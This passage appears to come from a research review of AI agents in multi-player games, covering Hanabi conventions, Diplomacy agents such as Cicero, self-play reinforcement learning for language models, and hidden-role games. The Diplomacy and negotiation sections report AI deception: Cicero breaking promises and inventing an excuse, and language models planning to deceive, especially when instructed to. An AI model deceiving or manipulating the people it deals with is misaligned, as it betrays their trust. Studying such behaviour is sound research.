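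In the nine-card game where agents must rely on their own memory, Other-Play scored 0 even with its own partner. Fable's programs scored 7.1 with themselves and 6.9 with programs from other runs, and Astra's scored 6.3 and 6.5. Both sets of programs outscored pairs of people, who averaged 5.7 over 25 games, but programs have an advantage in a memory game because they can store everything they see exactly. The people played with each other, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person and a program would do together.

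### Giving a program the players' own conventions

Strangers who play Hanabi often agree on conventions beforehand. One widely used set, from a community called the H-group, would have saved Bob's green 5. If that card is his oldest unhinted one, he would discard it next, so Alice hints "5" and Bob knows to keep it.

Chirra and colleagues gave models a written description of the beginner-level H-group conventions. They tested the resulting programs with the AH2AC2 bots and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the H-group conventions.

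| Method | Own partner | Another run | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable, H-group conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-Belief Learning and Fable did about equally well with the AH2AC2 bots, but Fable did far better with Will-Hanabi even before it received the written conventions. The conventions raised Fable's score with Will-Hanabi by more than 5 points but slightly lowered its score with the AH2AC2 bots, perhaps because many of the people in the recorded games used other conventions.

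The models could already recite most of the H-group rules, earning 83% to 89% of the points on recall questions, but they were worse at applying them to example hands, at 42% to 75%. In three-player games, the written rules also led to a more advanced move, the finesse. One player gives a hint about a card that can't be played yet, and the next player infers that they must hold the missing card and plays it. With the conventions, Astra's programs gave such a hint in 43% of the situations that allowed it, compared with 0.35% without them.

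The programs still scored lower than neural networks with partners of their own kind, probably because it is hard to write rules that track everything a long game reveals. The hybrid method trains a network by self-play and penalises it for departing from the program:

L(θ) = L_SP(θ) − 0.2 · E[ log π_θ(a_code | hᵢ) ]

Here L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, and a_code is the action that the program would take. The penalty is 0.14 if the network gives that action a probability of 50%, and 0.60 if it gives it 5%. The network can depart from the program when doing so earns enough reward, but the penalty encourages it to adopt the program's conventions instead of inventing its own. The network scores 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, higher than the 21.05 that two copies of Will-Hanabi score together.

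### No live partners yet

Chirra and colleagues didn't test any of these policies with people, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans. Will-Hanabi applies its conventions consistently, while a person may forget one, misread a hint or change strategy after a mistake. The AH2AC2 bots imitate people's recorded moves, but those records come from games with other people, so they aren't evidence of how someone would respond to an unfamiliar machine.

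Recent studies with live players have used older agents. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based bot and a learned agent that had trained with that bot. A similar experiment could pair the hybrid policies with H-group players and with people who don't know the conventions. Researchers would also need to ask both groups which partner they preferred.

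## Diplomacy: alliances between rivals

In the board game Diplomacy, a player may agree to a plan with no intention of carrying it out. Hanabi players have no reason to deceive each other in this way, because they share a score. Diplomacy is set just before the First World War, and each of its seven players controls a European power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They fight over a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player with more centres can build more armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 wins outright.

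Each turn begins with private one-to-one conversations, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Players can propose moves, promise peace, pass on rumours or lie, and agreements are not binding. All seven players then submit their orders at the same time. Each unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

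Most games end without an outright winner. A common scoring system then gives each player a share proportional to the square of the number of centres it holds. If the players hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the leader gets 100/238, or 42%, and the runner-up gets 27%. The shares always add up to 100%, so two players can gain by cooperating only if another player loses.

### Two against one

Suppose Turkey has a unit in Bulgaria, Italy has one in Greece, and Austria has one in Serbia, which borders both Bulgaria and Greece. Each unit has a strength of 1, plus 1 for each unit supporting it.

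| Orders | Attack v defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy attacks Bulgaria alone | 1 v 1 | Nobody moves |
| Italy attacks with Austria's support | 2 v 1 | Italy enters Bulgaria and the Turkish unit has to leave |
| The same, but Turkey supports Bulgaria from Constantinople | 2 v 2 | Nobody moves |

Italy can't take Bulgaria without help. Austria gains nothing from the attack itself, so Italy has to offer something in return, such as support on a later turn. If the attack succeeds, Greece is left empty. Austria, whose unit in Serbia is next to this supply centre, can then wait for Italy to return the favour or move into Greece. Italy has to weigh this risk before asking for support, and it won't know whether Austria gave that support until the orders are revealed.

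### Why self-play produces a poor ally

Much of the research uses no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't exchange messages and judge one another's intentions from their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, where self-play has a sound theoretical basis. In the seven-player game, a single agent trained on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six of these human-like agents.

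DORA had learned conventions far from those of human players, so its moves weren't what a human ally would expect. Agents trained to imitate people avoid this problem but play weakly.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches in a method called piKL. A human proxy supplies an anchor policy, τ, which gives the probability that a person would choose each action. An action here is a full set of orders for one player's units. The method assumes that player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

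Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected reward and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose. The weight λ sets how much this matters. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe the calculation for each turn:

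1. The program estimates the value Q(a) of each likely action, given its current predictions of what the others will do.
2. It computes a new policy for each player, with probabilities proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).
3. It averages this with the policies from earlier rounds of the calculation and repeats until the predictions settle.

Suppose that people in Austria's position keep their promise 90% of the time, and that breaking it would raise Austria's expected share of the score by 2 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, step 2 gives a 12% chance of betrayal, close to the human rate of 10%. With λ at 0.01 the chance is 45%, and at 0.001 betrayal is practically certain.

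Jacob and colleagues tested how well different versions predicted people's orders in 226 recorded games, and how well each scored against six copies of the imitation model. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, a weaker pull toward human play, it scored about 5% more than the same search without an anchor and also predicted people better. In games among a mixture of eight agents, however, piKL scored 32.9% and search without an anchor scored 31.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

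A later agent, Diplodocus, used piKL during self-play as well. It came first in a no-press tournament with people, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Diplodocus stayed close to human play but could still play aggressively. *AI Finds A Way* quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy project, about a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of Austria's home centres early. Players often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus still finished in a very strong position.

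### Cicero: from a plan to a message

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the full game, including conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. Imitation alone would have taught the model to sound like a player, but its messages might have been unrelated to its moves.

Cicero's developers labelled each training message with an "intent", meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. The model that produced these labels was trained on games in which players seemed truthful about their orders. The language model then learned to write messages that matched a given intent.

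1. It uses piKL to predict what the other players will do. The anchor policy takes the conversation into account, so a promise makes the promised move more likely. If breaking the promise would pay, the prediction shifts back towards betrayal.
2. It chooses the action with the highest value of u(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ at 0.003. This is a weaker pull towards human play than it assumes for the other players.
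3. From the moves its partner might plausibly make, it picks the one that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both players' moves, and filters check it.
5. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays the latest version.

In one test position, Cicero played France and offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its own fleet. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted that England would attack, and attacked first. When England agreed only if Cicero also moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place.

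Cicero's filters target different kinds of bad message. Sixteen classifiers are meant to detect nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that would make the intended moves less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that experts had marked as contradicting the plan. A further filter blocks any message that would lower Cicero's expected score. Cicero's messages describe its real plans, so without this filter it might warn a player that it was about to attack them.

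### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The website said it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that Cicero was in their games. Bakhtin and colleagues feared that people would treat Cicero differently if they knew it was an AI. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. No message during Cicero's games suggested that a player had recognised it, although one player voiced a suspicion after a game.

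These results show that Cicero played very well against people, but not how much its messages contributed, because a player with excellent tactics and ordinary messages could have had the same score.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Part of their evidence was the design, which bases each message on the moves Cicero plans to make. They also asked experts to judge unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations, and the experts found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan. Zijlstra likewise recalls that its messages matched its plans and that it generally wouldn't lie.

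Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records and reached the opposite conclusion. They count as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs for a purpose other than telling the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own. They give several examples:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and told Germany when England had been taken in.
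- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The examples refute a stronger statement by one of Cicero's developers, that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. But Park and colleagues picked out striking cases and didn't measure how common they were, so Cicero could still have been "largely honest".

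Cicero's design helps explain how a system built for honesty could do these things. Its planner chose only the moves for the current turn. A model that imitates people supplied the moves for later turns, so Cicero's promises about those turns were less closely tied to what it would do. The story about the girlfriend had nothing to do with moves, and the language model probably produced it because people write such things.

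Cicero's objective also had no penalty for breaking a promise. The only restraint was the pull towards what people would do after the same conversation. In the example where people keep their promise 90% of the time, 0.003 × ln(0.9/0.1) is about 0.007, so Cicero would betray its ally for any gain above 0.7 percentage points. Its new plan would then shape its messages, but the filter that protects its score could stop it from telling the ally about the plan, so Cicero could mislead the ally by staying silent.

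### Comparing its promises with people's

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often players broke promises in 24 games, with people filling 69 places and copies of Cicero filling the other 99. This time the human players knew that a machine was taking part. They entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation and marked any message they sent or received that they considered a lie.

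A program translated the messages into moves. It counted a commitment as broken if a player said they would make a move and then didn't order it. It counted persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
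| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did and was about half as good at persuading them. Yet people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since people caught only five of the 45 deliberate lies they told one another. People also lied more to Cicero, marking 273 of their messages to it as lies (about 5%), compared with about 2% of their messages to other people.

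The program's counts are rough too. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. It also looked only for specific moves, so it couldn't detect a false promise of alliance and might well have missed the one about the North Sea. Most likely, Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did but still deceived them sometimes. A comment on the study in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) goes further, describing Cicero's messages as not reflecting what it is really doing. That description is hard to reconcile with so few broken commitments.

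Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 59% of the places and would have won more than half the games even if they had played no better than people. The number of centres held at the end is a fairer comparison. Cicero averaged 7.9 centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, but the two were almost equal as Italy, at 4.1 and 3.9.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games between copies of Cicero to find out whether conversation helped. Only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. Messages limited to game moves helped most, but they added only 0.2 more centres than random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics, but copies of Cicero are hard to persuade, so conversation may have mattered more in its games with people.

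*Should I Trust You?*, a 2025 follow-up, uses reinforcement learning to detect deceptive proposals from the listener's perspective, based on how much the deceiver would gain and the victim would lose.

### Ordinary language models at the table

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and a large collection of human games. *DipLLM* (2025) replaces much of this with a language model fine-tuned for no-press Diplomacy. It averaged 23.0% of the score against a group of agents that included Cicero, where an equal share would be 14.3%. None of the agents used search in these games, so Cicero played below its full strength.

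Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play full games of Diplomacy without special training. The software describes the board in text that a 24-billion-parameter model can follow well enough to finish a match, though larger models played best.

Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the most successful models in an early public series of games lied to and betrayed the others. Every's later article, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, reports that GPT-5 did much better when instructed to play aggressively. As models gained centres, all but Claude Opus 4 rated their relations with the other powers as increasingly hostile. They may be right, because the other powers have good reason to unite against a leader.

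Researchers have also begun to study negotiation tactics, in addition to wins and broken promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in each message, such as reassuring the recipient, and relates them to success in the game. Training language models on Diplomacy by reinforcement learning is still expensive and does not always improve them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines two large training runs, only one of which improved the model, and puts the cost of training at about $30,000.

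### Cooperate to Compete: a game built around negotiation

Diplomacy is a poor test of negotiation if tactics decide most games. For *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a simpler conquest game based on Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first player to reach their goal wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private negotiation of up to eight messages, but agreements aren't binding. The player can also place up to two troops on an opponent's territory to help that opponent.

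The researchers ran more than 1,100 games. In 82 of them, one person played against three language models. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with a model in the person's place. The "mixed models" column averages over six models of different strengths from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families.

| Measure | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
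| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People bargained harder and rarely promised troops. O'Neill and colleagues also call them significantly less reliable partners, but the difference is significant only in comparison with Gemini. The gap of about five points between people and the mixed models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The difference in accepting deals without a counteroffer is more convincing, though it is also just short of significant in comparison with the mixed models (p = 0.057). The 40 participants all came from one university, and newer models have since overtaken most of those tested.

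Keeping agreements didn't mean the models were honest. Their written reasoning showed an intention to deceive in 20.2% of the mixed models' negotiations and 31.2% of Gemini's. There is no comparable figure for people because the game didn't record their private reasoning.

The researchers then changed the models' instructions, partly to make them negotiate more like people, and tested each change from 162 starting positions:

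| Instruction | Games won |
|---|---|
| None added | 22.2% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% |
| Negotiate with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Ask for more troops | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Removing negotiation cut the win rate almost in half, so negotiation matters far more here than it seemed to for Cicero. Each of the last three instructions improved on the original rate, but the evidence for each is moderate, and none would be quite statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three instructions.

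The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with an intention to deceive from 21.1% to 83.0%, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. The opponents were unmodified language models, which accepted most offers unchanged. People might notice the deception sooner, or refuse to deal with a player who had betrayed them before. Not every player can gain from the instruction, since only one of the four wins. O'Neill and colleagues suggest training agents on the game next, but warn that self-play may not prepare an agent for opponents whose goals and weaknesses differ from its own.

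## Language models that learn and compete in text games

Most of the language models that played Diplomacy and *Cooperate to Compete* learned nothing from winning or losing. Researchers have begun to use game results as a reward, which requires adapting methods built for simpler players. A StarCraft agent picks one action from a short list, whereas a language model writes a reply, often with more than a thousand characters of reasoning, and the game extracts the move from it. The language model also starts with relevant knowledge, because its training text includes explanations of tic-tac-toe, analyses of poker and descriptions of how people bargain and lie.

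### From the final result to each word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that at turn k the game is in state s_k and the model replies with tokens o₁ to o_T. The probability of the whole reply, a_k, is the product of the token probabilities:

π(a_k | s_k) = π(o₁ | s_k) · π(o₂ | s_k, o₁) · … · π(o_T | s_k, o₁, …, o_{T−1})

A policy-gradient method treats a model's reply as one action with one advantage. The reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so reinforcing the reply raises the probability of every token in it. A muddled sentence of reasoning therefore gets the same credit as a good move that follows it.

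In PPO, the advantage comes from a critic. For a language model, this usually means training a second large network. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, avoids that cost by having the model attempt the same task several times. The advantage of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If a model wins six of eight games from the same starting position, each win has an advantage of +0.58 and each loss has an advantage of −1.73. If it wins all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those games. The average result of the eight games replaces the critic's forecast only for the start of the game, so it can't show which turn lost the game.

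### SPIRAL: a separate baseline for each role

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and its instructions tell it which role it has. The only reward, R, comes at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each game and role, the program keeps a running average b and computes

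b ← 0.95 · b + 0.05 · R, then A = R − b

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has an average reward of +0.4 and the second −0.4, and a game ends in a draw. The draw moves these averages, which serve as baselines, to +0.38 and −0.38. Subtracting them from the draw's reward of 0 gives an advantage of −0.38 for the first player, who usually does better, and +0.38 for the second. A single average over both players would always be zero, because one player's win is the other's loss, so both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the draw.

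The baseline works like a critic whose inputs are the game and the role, but not the state of the board. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

Training the baseline models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model improved their average score on eight reasoning tests, six of them mathematical.

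| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2.0 and 1.4. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to answer in a usable form.

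Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won less often than random play in both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker. On three games absent from training, the trained model won 31.6% of Snake games (up from 7.8% before training), 99.8% of Pig Dice games (up from 0.2%) and 84.0% of Truth and Deception games (up from 49.6%). But an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 25.2%, 97.6% and 75.5% of these games, respectively. In the negotiation game, it won 46.2%, compared with 33.2% for the trained model.

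Self-play helped more than practice against a fixed opponent. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning gains levelled off once it found ways to exploit that opponent. Training against random play did not improve reasoning.

### MARSHAL: credit by turn and by role

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a cooperative game, Mini Hanabi, to tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker. They also changed how GRPO assigns credit. If a player in role p receives rewards r₁ to r_K over its K turns, the advantage of turn k is

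A_k = R_k − mean(Rᵖ), where R_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + … + r_K

and the mean covers all the turns that players in that role took in the batch. In Mini Hanabi, the team earns a point for each successful card. If a player's three turns bring 1, 0 and 1 points, the values of R_k are 2, 1 and 1. With a mean of 1.2, the advantages are +0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. A turn no longer gets credit for points the team had already scored.

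The baseline is still crude because it doesn't account for late turns having fewer points left to earn, so their advantages tend to be low however well the model plays. This doesn't bias the average update, but it adds noise that a critic with the position as input would remove. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker give a game reward only at the end, so returns differ between turns only because of the extra rewards that Yuan and colleagues gave for valid formatting and short replies.

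Each training game has a harder counterpart used only for testing. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores, where 100 is the best possible.

| Training game | Before | After | Held-out game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 48.4 | 54.1 | Connect Four | 10.5 | 21.6 |
| Kuhn Poker | 33.1 | 44.5 | Leduc Hold'em | 7.3 | 53.9 |
| Mini Hanabi | 27.0 | 55.3 | Simple Hanabi | 4.6 | 37.3 |

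Yuan and colleagues also placed the smaller Qwen3-4B in two systems where several copies of a model answer questions together. Its average score on seven reasoning tests rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in a debating system and from 79.1 to 82.2 in a cooperative one called AutoGen. The largest gain was ten percentage points on competition mathematics, or three more correct answers out of 30.

Based on experiments on individual parts of the method, Yuan and colleagues' credit rule seems to help overall, though not in every game. When they replaced it with SPIRAL's rule but kept their own games, the Simple Hanabi score fell from 36.8 to 5.5, although the Kuhn Poker score rose slightly. Removing only the turn-level credit from a model trained on tic-tac-toe lowered its Mini Hanabi score from 50.5 to 34.8 but raised its Kuhn Poker scores in both roles.

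Training against a fixed opponent again produced narrow skills. A model trained this way on tic-tac-toe scored higher at that game than the self-play model, partly because its training opponent was also one of the test opponents. It scored lower at Connect Four. A model trained this way on poker scored zero in Leduc Hold'em, a poker variant, and in all four games other than poker.

### Hidden roles: learning from a win or a loss

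Two-player games leave out much of social life, such as persuading a group or working out who is secretly on which side. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on three games with these features. In Werewolves, two werewolves who know each other hide among four villagers. Each night they kill a player, and one villager, the Seer, learns whether a player of its choice is a werewolf. Each day everyone speaks and votes on whom to execute. In Undercover, two players have a slightly different secret word from the rest. In Insider, one player secretly knows a word that the others try to guess.

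1. The model first imitates turns that stronger models took in games they won.
2. It then takes one seat. Frozen copies from step 1 are its teammates, and a different model, Gemma-3-27B, plays the opposing team.
3. It plays each of 36 starting set-ups eight times. GRPO compares the eight results, so the luck of the set-up largely cancels out, and gives every turn in a game the same advantage.
4. The model updates its policy and repeats step 3, 180 times in the main run.

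The next table shows the percentage of games in which the models beat Gemma-3-27B. The held-out games are Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, which also involve hidden roles.

| Model | Training games: untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Held-out games: untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 19.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
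| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 56.7 | 81.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2 | 61.4 | 82.2 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 55.6 |

The gains on the training games are well supported. A repeat of the main run reached a win rate of 81.4%, while a strategy guide written by GPT-5 raised the untrained 4B model's win rate only to 41.7%. The 4B model's gain on the held-out games is less certain, because He and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on those games. At the same point in training, the repeat run scored 38.1% on them, slightly below imitation alone. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8%, so a gain of about six points is a safer estimate than the main run's 15.

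The training taught players on the majority side to act together. Seers revealed what they had learned in 63% of their speeches, up from 35% after imitation, and villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. In the held-out games, the share of majority votes that went against a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%.

Hidden players learned to accuse players they knew to be innocent more often (34% of speeches, up from 22%). They less often stated known falsehoods (8%, down from 13%), which are easier to disprove than unfounded accusations.

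The 4B model's skills carried over to a new opponent only on the majority side. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training, its majority-side win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. Its hidden-side win rate stayed at 37.5% against Qwen but had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma, probably because the model had learned what deceived Gemma in particular.

More training made the specialisation worse. After 240 updates, the 4B model won 85.6% of the training games but only 44.7% of the held-out ones. In Chameleon, a player who doesn't know the secret word has to guess it when caught. One caught player said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed its own earlier clue.

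Self-play also did worse here than in the two-player studies. When one model controlled both teams, it reached 42.8% on the held-out games and then broke down, writing replies that ran to the maximum length. He and colleagues also cite another 2026 study of hidden-role games, in which win-or-lose rewards alone didn't reliably teach models to identify the hidden players.

### The Concordia contest: new situations and new company

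*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (December 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested how well language models cooperate in unfamiliar situations without further training. Twenty-five teams submitted agents built on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. Each team wrote a program that controlled what the model read, remembered and calculated. Players described what they wanted to do in ordinary language, and a game master decided what happened.

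| Scenario | What the players face |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends prefer different pubs but want to go together, and a pub may close unexpectedly. |
| Haggling | Merchants negotiate prices over several rounds. |
| Labor Collective Action | A strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but each loses pay by striking. |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the stag hunt. |
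| State Formation | Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, and the elders need their own villagers' support. |

The contest followed Melting Pot's protocol, in which copies of an agent make up either the majority or the minority of a group that also includes unfamiliar players. Those players included naive altruists, stubborn players and some who cooperated only if others did. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had never seen, with new co-players, and the best few agents then played with one another.

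The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five clearly beat a baseline agent designed to choose rationally. The top agents differed from that baseline mainly in their estimated ability to persuade others. The weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which a player may need to do when another player breaks a strike, for instance.

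Persuasion, enforcing or following norms, negotiation and coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required it. The effect of persuasion is hard to isolate because the organisers marked every scenario except Haggling as requiring it. In the records of play, agents also lost track of their goals, acted selfishly or departed from the strategy in their own program. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these failures are weak evidence of the limits of current models. Several teams also reported much higher scores during development, which suggests that they fitted their agents to the practice scenarios.

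### Players that read each other's programs

An agent in the Concordia contest had to judge its partners by what they said and did. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code before choosing a move. This allows new kinds of agreement. For example, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. In a single prisoner's dilemma with Press and Dyson's payoffs, two copies of this program get 3 points each. A player who submits a different program against it gets at most 1, because it defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

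In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Over ten matches, both players saw each other's code after each match and wrote new programs. The researchers told some players to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

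All three kinds of player generally scored highest with a cooperative partner. Deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't score much higher than them. Cooperative players lost only a moderate amount to the others because they wrote defences into their code. The programs analysed the opponent's code mostly in the first match. Later programs relied more on the history of play, and the model adapted its strategy between matches.

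The researchers then calculated which kinds of player would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable, so being able to read a partner's code allowed cooperation but did not guarantee it.

### Recalling the game or reasoning about the partner

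A model that plays tit-for-tat may have worked out how to treat its partner, or it may be repeating the best-known strategy in the literature. To test for this, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 published strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a cooperator. They then removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names. In another version, they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

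| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, told to reason step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, told to reason step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models lost little accuracy, so they were mostly following the logic of the code rather than recognising famous names. This is good evidence that they can reason about a partner whose rules they can see, though most partners' rules are hidden. It doesn't show that the models wrote their own strategies without recalling known ones.

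Gains on reasoning tests also may not mean that a model has learned new skills. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which meaningless rewards improved some models' mathematics, apparently by activating habits learned from earlier text. Liu and colleagues' training against random opponents failed, which is evidence against this explanation for their results, but self-play may still have only made existing skills easier to use.

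Models can rely less on recall in unfamiliar games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) points to ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have to discover a game's rules and goal without written instructions. But those games have a single player, so they don't test reasoning about partners. The hidden-role study comes closer to testing this in an unfamiliar setting because it included an unseen opponent. The models' deception stopped working against that opponent, but their teamwork held up.

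### Is a better player a better partner?

Most of these scores come from models that played alongside copies of themselves. Yuan and colleagues measured success at Hanabi this way, although Hanabi agents that score near-perfectly with their own partners have often failed with unfamiliar ones. In the hidden-role tests, one trained model controlled every player on its team. Its villagers sometimes agreed on a target by repeating the Seer's speech word for word, which could confuse a teammate who expects arguments.

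The results from AutoGen don't settle whether cooperative games teach cooperation. A model trained only on Mini Hanabi averaged 81.5 in that system, but so did one trained only on Kuhn Poker. Removing Mini Hanabi from the full set of games lowered the average from 82.2 to 80.3, which gives some support to cooperative training. Yuan and colleagues also examined wrong answers in the debating system and found fewer interaction failures, such as ignoring what another agent had said, after training. That is more direct evidence of better teamwork than a higher score in mathematics.

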